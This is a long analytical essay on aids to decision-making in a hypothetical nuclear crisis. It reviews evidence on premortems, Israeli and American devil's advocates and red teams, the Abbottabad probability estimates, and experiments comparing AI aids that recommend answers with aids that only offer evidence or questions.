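In what psychologists call prospective hindsight, people imagine that a future event has already happened and look back on it. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested what makes it work. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. Certainty mattered more than timing. People explaining a certain event gave longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes. In the border war, then, the adviser's claim that the adversary has used a nuclear weapon probably matters more than the claim that ten days have passed. An adviser who tactfully asked the group to imagine that the strike might have gone badly could lose much of the benefit.

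Treating the event as certain increased the number of reasons by about 30 per cent. Klein's article describes this as a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But Collins points out that Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of five methods. Confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or only cons. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most useful, because both groups looked for weaknesses but only the premortem group had to assume that the plan had failed.

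The students then came up with solutions, and their confidence recovered, most of all in the premortem group. A president's advisers might likewise finish the exercise reassured by their own fixes to the strike plan. That would be reasonable if the fixes were good, but the experiment couldn't test whether the students' solutions were good. It also couldn't show whether the students had been overconfident at the start, because nobody knew how the plan would have turned out.

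Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, got a similar result with 53 students and a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, the premortem worked about as well for individuals as for groups. If that holds, a leader who prefers to think alone could still use the method, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

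The premortem's advantage over asking for the worst case is less certain. In an experiment with 72 people, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In another, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

### Whether plans and decisions improve

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The participants worked in teams of four to six and had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes.

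The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, and the premortem teams were better at finding them. This result is more convincing than a change in confidence because the researchers could compare the lists with what had actually happened. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same subject, argues that tools for analysing historical data are not enough to find unprecedented risks. This argument applies even more to nuclear crises, since there have been so few.

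There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. Fifty-two US Army cadets worked in small teams on six field exercises with tight time limits, using a premortem in half of them and a standard military method of evaluating plans in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is encouraging for planning under time pressure, but the cadets could see at once whether their plan was working, which a president often can't.

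None of these experiments tested whether a premortem helps people reject a bad plan, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams during a year-long project. On average, each team listed about 18 reasons why its game might fail and 17 ways to prevent this. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who admired the method, guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted "won't cause it to be abandoned", only adjusted. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the remark as praise, and for most business projects it is. But if the president shouldn't strike at all, a premortem that improves the strike plan could do harm by making the strike look safer.

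### When a long list backfires

A premortem might even make people more confident in a bad plan. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, which is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was predictable. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some also read that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers asked some of those who knew the result to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The figures below come from the second of two experiments, which had 79 students.

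| What the students did | Average probability given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Read no result | 48% |
| Read the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Read the result and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Read the result and listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives managed almost nine on average, but found it hard. According to the researchers, the students took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win. An adviser who struggles to think of a tenth way that the strike could lead to nuclear use might similarly conclude that the strike is fairly safe.

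That experiment was about the past, but Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, reported a similar pattern in 227 students' predictions about an upcoming exam. Four weeks beforehand, students who listed three things that might make them do badly rated their chance of success at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for those who listed nothing. Just before the exam, students who had to list twelve such things gave an average of 8.0, compared with 7.0 for those who listed nothing.

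In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Sanna and Schwarz also reported that the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. If so, someone leading a premortem could warn the group that most people run out of ideas quickly.

These results need more caution than most. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after another researcher found odd statistical patterns in his data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports eight retractions, including a paper on the same feeling of ease or difficulty. The 2002 paper is not among those it names. But the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack found that the effects in Sanna's remaining papers on the subject were all far larger than other researchers usually get, and advised against citing them (Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*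 (2021)). Norbert Schwarz, the co-author, who was not present when Sanna ran the experiments, replied that the pattern fits many other experiments and that there was no reason to doubt it would replicate.

Those other experiments are also disputed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many of them and found a moderate effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schimmack reanalysed the literature in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) and estimated that the typical effect is close to zero. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) ran four studies, one of them a repeat of an early experiment with 661 people. In three of the four, participants found the longer task harder, as expected, but this had no detectable effect on their judgments. The backfire may not be real, but there is little downside to asking advisers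 for a few causes and letting them add more, instead of demanding ten.

### If a machine writes the list

A language model could write twenty causes of failure in seconds, so the advisers would never have to struggle to think of a tenth. If the theory behind the backfire is right, getting the list so easily might have the opposite effect and make failure seem likely, however good the plan was. The advisers would need to remember that a model can produce a long list for any plan.

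The model would also lack any information the advisers had kept to themselves. In Klein's example, the crucial fact about the laptops came from a person who had kept quiet. If the advisers see the model's polished list before they have written anything, one with an awkward doubt may assume it covers everything important. It would be safer for them to write their own lists first and then use the model to add causes nobody had thought of.

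In some recent research, language models do the imagining instead of people. *InvThink* (2025) uses premortem reasoning to make a model's own answers safer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts that tell a model to imagine that a year has passed and the event it is forecasting has definitely happened, and then that it definitely hasn't. Neither paper examines whether people judge their own plans better. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) does involve people, using AI to help them think ahead about the purpose of a meeting, but this is very different from testing a plan.

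*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a design that would suit a premortem aid better. People reviewed plans that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for writing tasks, some with errors inserted by the researchers. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, some answered "what if" questions about the whole plan, some did both and some did neither. Researchers could similarly hide a flaw in a strike plan, such as a target that is a communications site also serving the adversary's nuclear forces. They could then compare advisers who wrote their own list, advisers who read a machine's list, and advisers who did both, writing first. The number of advisers who found the flaw would be a more useful measure than how much confidence they lost.

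### Premortems in government

Some nuclear and defence institutions have used premortems. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River Site, which processes material for nuclear weapons. The site credits the method with greatly improving its project teams' ability to identify risks. But these premortems were for projects, which, unlike a nuclear crisis, involve no adversary trying to guess the next move.

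*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) comes closer to a president's problem. Miller and Rosenblum are former Pentagon officials who have used premortems on American defence strategies. Jim Miller led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and they report that every premortem taught the team something new. They describe three dangers. Opponents inside the government can use the list to attack the plan, someone can leak it to the press or Congress, and participants can water the plan down in a futile attempt to remove all risk. So they held their premortems in a trusted group and kept no written record. This may have helped people speak freely, but it means nobody outside the group can check whether the strategies improved. A software aid would normally record everything the advisers typed, and they might be less honest if they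 knew that.

In *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, a 2023 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues propose premortems as a remedy for overconfidence in nuclear policy. They consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, several of whom had seen overconfidence cause problems during their careers. Some of their examples involved absolute faith in deterrence or in a government's ability to control escalation once a conflict had begun. In the proposed exercise, a group imagines a failure such as the accidental use of a nuclear weapon, works backwards to possible causes, and takes steps to make them less likely.

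The proposal is only a paragraph long, and the paper doesn't report a test of it. Messmer and colleagues mainly intend the exercise for training in calm periods, so that officials have better habits when a crisis leaves little time to think. Senior officials may be the hardest to train. Former officials told the researchers that some senior figures thought they didn't need training, and that starting with more junior staff would be easier.

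Messmer and colleagues also warn that training won't be enough unless groups change how they make decisions. They suggest leaving at least a day or a night between discussing an issue and deciding it, when the situation allows. The torpedo teams needed only 45 minutes, so the advisers in the border war would have time for one premortem on the strike and another on waiting before the president decided in the morning.

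## Official dissenters in Israel and the United States

Advisers can skip a premortem or leave a matrix blank, but some governments have made disagreement somebody's job. Israel has had a devil's advocate inside its military intelligence service since the 1970s. The devil's advocate reportedly gave a correct warning in 2023, but it changed nothing. American military commands set up red teams after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2011, President Barack Obama received a deliberately sceptical estimate of whether Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Pakistan, but bin Laden turned out to be there.

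### Israel's devil's advocate

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had seen many signs of an attack but explained them away because it was convinced that Egypt would not fight until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this conviction the *conceptzia*, or concept. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) traces the devil's advocate unit to a recommendation by the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war.

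The unit belongs to Aman and challenges the assessments of Aman's much larger research division. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review published by the Israeli think tank INSS, describes a 2023 history of the unit whose writers had access to internal documents. They found that the unit was most effective when the head of Aman trusted the person running it. They also found that a unit meant to shock people strains its relations with the analysts it criticises and often knows less about the details than they do. Often the analysts hadn't stated their view clearly enough for anyone to challenge it. A software aid would have the same problem, since it can't argue against a view the advisers haven't stated.

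The history's standard for the unit is whether it makes analysts sharpen their reasoning, not whether it proves right. This standard is reasonable for people who have to oppose whatever the analysts think, but it makes failure hard to detect.

The unit has had some successes. During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such missiles. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, a post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, says the devil's advocate had argued that it did. But in 2008 the unit's head reportedly said that its contrary assessments had seldom proved right. That is to be expected if the analysts it challenges are good at their jobs. Because the unit disagrees whether or not the analysts are right, a leader can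 learn only from its reasons, not from the fact that it disagrees.

### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack* reports that the Israeli military's first official account, published in February 2025, concluded that the military had "failed in its mission to protect Israeli civilians". Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the main error was that every level, military and political, failed to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. Leaders believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review among the military's findings, although Israel had a unit for that purpose.

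The unit's own actions are less certain. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by Israel's Channel 12, which quoted a letter that the unit's head wrote eight weeks after the attack. In it, he recalled sending out two notes, on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He also recalled making this argument at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

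Hanauer and Connell repeat this account but rely on the same broadcaster, so they don't confirm it independently. The officer had an obvious interest in showing he had given warning. But he named dates and wrote that the notes had gone to all the decision-makers in the military and the political leadership, so many people could have contradicted him.

Even a leader who believed the officer might have prepared for the wrong attack. The published extracts predict a confrontation and give political reasons for it, but they don't describe a mass invasion. More junior people had evidence of that threat. A sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas forces had been practising a plan for a large attack. Israel had obtained the plan and code-named it Jericho Wall. A lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario sounded imaginary. Border sentries also reported people with maps examining the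 fence almost constantly. There is no public sign that anyone combined the officer's reasons for expecting an attack soon with the sergeant's evidence of how Hamas might carry it out.

Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone acted on the unit's warnings. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, made the first known request by a senior leader for a sceptical review, after aides woke him at 3:30 on the morning of the attack. Amit Saar, the head of the research division, has said he had also drafted an urgent warning to the prime minister. He planned to send it after a religious holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday.

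By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell call this inadequate, but doubt that any number of staff could have convinced leaders so sure of their view. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that politicians' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. A commission of inquiry could ask which politicians read the notes and how they interpreted them. In February 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still resisting such a commission, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

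Aman has since begun a large reform. Its officials told the Israeli press that preventing the next failure will depend on listening to people who challenge assumptions, even junior soldiers (Israel National News). Israel set up the devil's advocate fifty years ago for much the same reason.

### The American version that nobody set up

American intelligence had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted "an automatic challenge" to any consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how his staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed the managers it would affect. Most of the managers opposed it. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everybody knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with the result, other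 than worry. George Carver, who supervised the senior analysts responsible for national estimates, thought it would confuse policymakers.

The staff noticed that managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal in which a devil's advocate would work only on papers that were unusually important or controversial, or where a mistake would have very serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The CIA set up a permanent group of contrarians, the Red Cell, only after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

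### Red teams in military commands

The armed forces took up the idea after the invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, underestimated sectarian violence and failed to foresee that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could fuel an insurgency. In response, the Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and question assumptions. Within a decade, many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, had adopted similar methods (Gerber 2026, *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*).

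Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. The team mostly examined its own side's reasoning, mapping the assumptions a plan depended on and pressing the planners about the weak ones. A wargame tests a plan against the enemy's moves instead, so a plan can do well in one and still rely on an allied army that won't fight.

In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after the NATO-led mission ended, and that President Bashar al-Assad of Syria would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. According to Gerber, the planners accepted that the team might be right but struggled to act on this. They had no clear way to write a contingency plan without an order, and no reason to make a difficult job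 harder. They also did not have to show the alternatives to decision-makers.

Gerber chose these two examples more than a decade later, knowing how both countries had turned out. The team presumably also questioned assumptions that proved correct, but the account doesn't include those cases.

The Army closed its school in 2021 without naming a successor. Many commands kept "red cells" that imitate the adversary but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own plans. Gerber blames time pressure, limited resources and commanders' dislike of being challenged. Marchio, writing two years after the school closed, confirms that the commands greatly expanded their use of red teams but does not mention a decline. The account of the closures therefore rests on Gerber, who wants to revive the practice.

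Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear a red team's findings and planners to explain in writing why they set any of them aside. American intelligence agencies already have a similar rule for alternative explanations. Such a requirement would be easy to build into a challenge aid, but a busy planner could meet it in a few seconds by typing "considered and rejected."

This kind of review matters for nuclear weapons because planners draw up most of the president's options long before a crisis. One option might assume that the adversary will recognise a limited strike as limited. A president with ten minutes to choose can't investigate that assumption, but a red team could have done so years earlier.

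### Four estimates for President Obama

In the spring of 2011, the CIA was watching a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which it had found by following a man thought to have been bin Laden's courier. The evidence fit bin Laden, but it also fit another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates that journalists later reported of how likely it was that bin Laden was there.

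| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden | 95% |
| Most people at a key meeting | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| The most sceptical, including the red team | 30–40% |

Accounts differ on who gave the lowest figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute it to a red team told to question the evidence. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), attributes an estimate of about 40 per cent to Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center.

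There were good reasons to want a fresh look at the evidence. Some people thought the CIA team leader was reading it too hopefully. Morell had taken part in the debate over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the mistaken conclusion that it did had made him wary of building a case from fragments.

Obama found the spread of numbers unhelpful and complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", roughly as Carver had predicted in 1974. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he decided that the odds were about fifty-fifty. After the raid he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (rebroadcast by WUSF, 2014). In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay doubts that Obama had settled on any odds and thinks he accepted that he had to decide without knowing.

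Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the confusion was avoidable. They imagine two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws one marble has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one, because ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally believable should act as if the chance were 60 per cent. If the higher estimate seems twice as credible, the chance should be treated as 67 per cent. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is 69 per cent, well above fifty-fifty, so Obama seems to have given the sceptics too much weight.

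They would go further and discount the red team's estimate because it was told to be sceptical. Halving its weight raises the average to 73 per cent. But they suspect the CIA team leader of bias in the other direction, and halving both weights brings the average back to 69 per cent. If the red team searched hard for flaws and then reported honestly how likely it thought the claim was, however, its estimate deserves full weight. Anyone who commissions a red team could avoid this ambiguity by asking for its objections and its honest estimate separately.

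Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start with a 5 per cent estimate of the chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent signs of war, Bayes' rule gives 84 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the people debating Abbottabad had mostly seen the same intelligence. Assuming this would be riskier in a fast-moving nuclear crisis, and an aid that averaged the advisers' numbers could badly understate the danger.

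Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to say how much further information might change an estimate, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose the more suspicious advisers in the imaginary border war put the chance of a first strike at 24 per cent, and a satellite will pass over the warhead store at dawn. They see a one in five chance that it will show warheads leaving, which would raise their estimate to 80 per cent; otherwise the estimate will fall to 10 per cent. These possibilities average out at 24 per cent, so tonight's estimate stays the same, but the president has a good reason to wait for dawn, and a much weaker one if no new information is coming.

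Their advice to give the president a single number has a drawback, though. Morell said that people disagreed because of their past experience, not because they had seen different intelligence, and a president who heard only "69 per cent" would not learn this. An aid could show the combined figure alongside the reason the estimates differed.

The sceptics probably made Obama less sure that bin Laden was there, but he ordered the raid anyway. Bin Laden was there, so any doubt they raised made the president's estimate less accurate. That doesn't prove they were wrong to doubt it, because events correctly given a 40 per cent chance still happen four times in ten.

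### Why some dissent got through

The 2011 red team answered the same question as everyone else, about a decision Obama was about to make, and its answer reached him. The Israeli officer challenged a general belief about Hamas, and nobody who received his notes had to reply. Central Command's red team worked on actual plans, but its objections could stop with the planners. These differences suggest that a leader in a nuclear crisis would pay more attention to a challenge about the decision at hand, especially one the leader had asked for, than to a program that sends out doubts every morning.

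But the leaders differed too. Obama was inclined to be cautious about the evidence, while Israel's leaders were committed to the idea that Hamas wanted calm. If that explains why only one of them listened, a better procedure or a better-designed aid might not have helped in Israel. A handful of cases can't settle the question. Obama also had time for roughly 40 intelligence reviews of the compound, so his case is more relevant to the days of a crisis than to the minutes after a missile warning.

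The historical record is also lopsided, because inquiries follow disasters. If Israel had reinforced the Gaza border in late September 2023 and Hamas had called off the attack, the officer's warning would have looked like a false alarm, and no inquiry would have shown that it was right. Mistaken dissent drops out of the record too, since nobody investigates when a devil's advocate predicts a war that never comes.

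## Experiments with aids that withhold a recommendation

A program could play devil's advocate in every decision, including those an official devil's advocate can't attend. In experiments with individuals, researchers have compared programs that name an answer with programs that only supply evidence or questions. People who see only evidence or questions are less likely to repeat the program's mistakes, but they haven't consistently made better decisions overall, partly because they also miss some of its correct answers.

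### Evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, more than a hundred people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster. Most decision software resembles Bluster. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses and makes no recommendation.

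Miller's example is a screen for a doctor examining a patch of skin. It lists seven possible diagnoses, with the three most plausible in bold. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for and against it. The patch's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and location on the patient's back support the diagnosis. Its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can look at melanoma in the same way before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for skin cancer images.

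Choosing what to bold is already a judgment, and a doctor who relies on the bold type may never look at the other four diagnoses. In the imaginary border war, a tool that bolded "first strike" and "exercise" but not "fear" could mislead the advisers without recommending anything.

Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers made a quick diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. If leaders are similar, a president's early hunch need not be a problem, as long as the president tests it.

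Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions when there is time to explore the options. A crisis that lasts days allows that time, but the minutes after a missile warning do not. Miller also admits that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment so that the person has to think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists for this. With an AI aid, one method is to show users the recommendation only after they have committed to their own answer.

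*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation and explanation at once. In the cognitive forcing designs, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

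| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Repeated the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did far better. Across all the meals, the two ways of giving advice worked equally well.

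In a warning centre, an officer could record a judgment of the sensor data before seeing the computer's verdict, but this might work badly under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had answered first were less likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had less time. An officer short of time might therefore stick to a wrong first answer.

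### Questions instead of answers

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and some got the relevant information as a question. People given questions spotted more of the flawed statements than people given explanations, even though the AI giving the explanations was always right.

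One statement cited a player who had stabbed someone after losing a game as evidence that violent video games cause aggression. The AI asked whether this meant anyone who plays such a game will be aggressive. According to Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, 70 per cent of participants then noticed the fallacy, while half had accepted the argument when it was presented as a plain statement.

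That question leads straight to the flaw, which the system had already identified. The experiment therefore shows that questions can be a good way to deliver a correct answer, but not what happens when the system is wrong. In the border war, an aid might ask, "Would a frightened adversary move its launchers too?" or "Can you risk being wrong about a first strike?" Neither question recommends an action, but they push the president in opposite directions. Microsoft's design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends using questions but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them with a system's actual users.

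Experts may also find the questions too obvious. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a tool that predicted how well treatments for back pain would work and asked questions about each case. The specialists generally doubted that the questions would help them reflect. They already considered a patient's previous operations, and thought age mattered less than the tool implied. But they thought the questions might be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for less experienced colleagues.

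The specialists wanted questions that covered something outside their normal reasoning and that they could answer and act on. A president's advisers would probably find "Could this be an exercise?" boring, but they could act on "Has anyone compared the dates of last year's exercises?" Fischer and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure whether the questions changed any decisions.

### Evidence and recommendations compared

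Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with a conventional aid. They asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evaluative version showed the evidence for and against each price. The conventional one showed a recommendation and the evidence behind it. Another version showed the same evidence as the conventional one but hid the recommendation. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

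The model gave each fact a weight, the logarithm of the fact's probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Facts with positive weights support the hypothesis, and those with negative weights count against it. With the numbers from the border war, the adversary's leaders are about 1.7 times as likely to enter bunkers if they are planning a first strike as if they aren't, which gives a weight of about +0.5. A quiet offer of talks is 0.375 times as likely, so its weight is about −1.0. The movement of the launchers is equally likely either way, so its weight is zero. Unlike the marks in an ACH matrix, these weights show how strong each piece of evidence is.

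| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Showing people evidence on every answer instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the model's mistakes by 21 percentage points, but also increased their disagreement with its correct answers by 7 points. Their Brier scores, which measure how well confidence matched results, improved slightly. Someone who always claimed a 50 per cent chance of being right would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group.

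For one house, the evidence strongly favored the wrong price, and every participant who saw the evidence on all three prices chose that one. An adversary could mislead a president's advisers in the same way by planting false reports, and withholding a recommendation would not protect them.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme linked some of them. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people given no AI help, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, and evidence alone. People given only evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

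Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present, and adding an explanation lowered it further. People shown only the evidence had a threshold that was not significantly different from that of people working without AI. In a warning centre, people with a lower threshold would detect more real attacks but also raise more false alarms. Two aids could therefore be equally accurate overall while one led to more false alarms, which could start a war.

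Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it isn't obviously worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold for saying so also brought people closer to neutral. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others.

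*AI Knows Best?* (2025) provides better evidence on expertise. It compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, members of the public were wrong about 76 per cent of the time, and the tutors, despite their experience, were still wrong 66 per cent of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

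Adding an explanation to a recommendation can make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and accuracy was no better than with the prediction alone. Sources that people can check may be more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources.

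Another kind of aid comments on the user's own reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, 2025) compared a tool that recommended investments with one that commented on the user's reasons for a plan. People spread their money slightly better with the commenting tool and made fewer trades. The recommending tool gave them more new ideas and took less effort. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, early recommendations can make people fixate on one idea, while comments may come after they have made up their minds. An adviser who cannot explain what the missile launchers are doing might therefore get little from an aid that only comments on existing ideas.

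### Where a recommendation does better

The strongest evidence for giving a recommendation comes from a study of clinicians under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians from six hospital systems heard accounts of 12 simulated patients, modelled on real cases at a children's hospital, and had to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The accounts averaged about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to answer.

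For some patients, clinicians saw a screen that organised the medical information as it came in. For others, the screen also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, which could easily be chance. Neither screen slowed the clinicians down. The screen with recommendations therefore helped trained people working to a deadline, but the difference between the two screens was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommending was better than showing the information alone.

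The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the recommendations contributed. Clinicians had often answered before the advice appeared, and a correct recommendation led them to switch from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. Among final answers chosen before the end of the account, 64 per cent were right when a recommendation was coming and 55 per cent when none was, although the screens were the same up to that point.

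The late recommendation worked as a challenge for some clinicians. One emergency doctor found it useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 clinicians ignored the recommendations. Some worried about legal trouble if the records showed they had overruled the machine. A national security adviser might similarly worry about an inquiry after a war.

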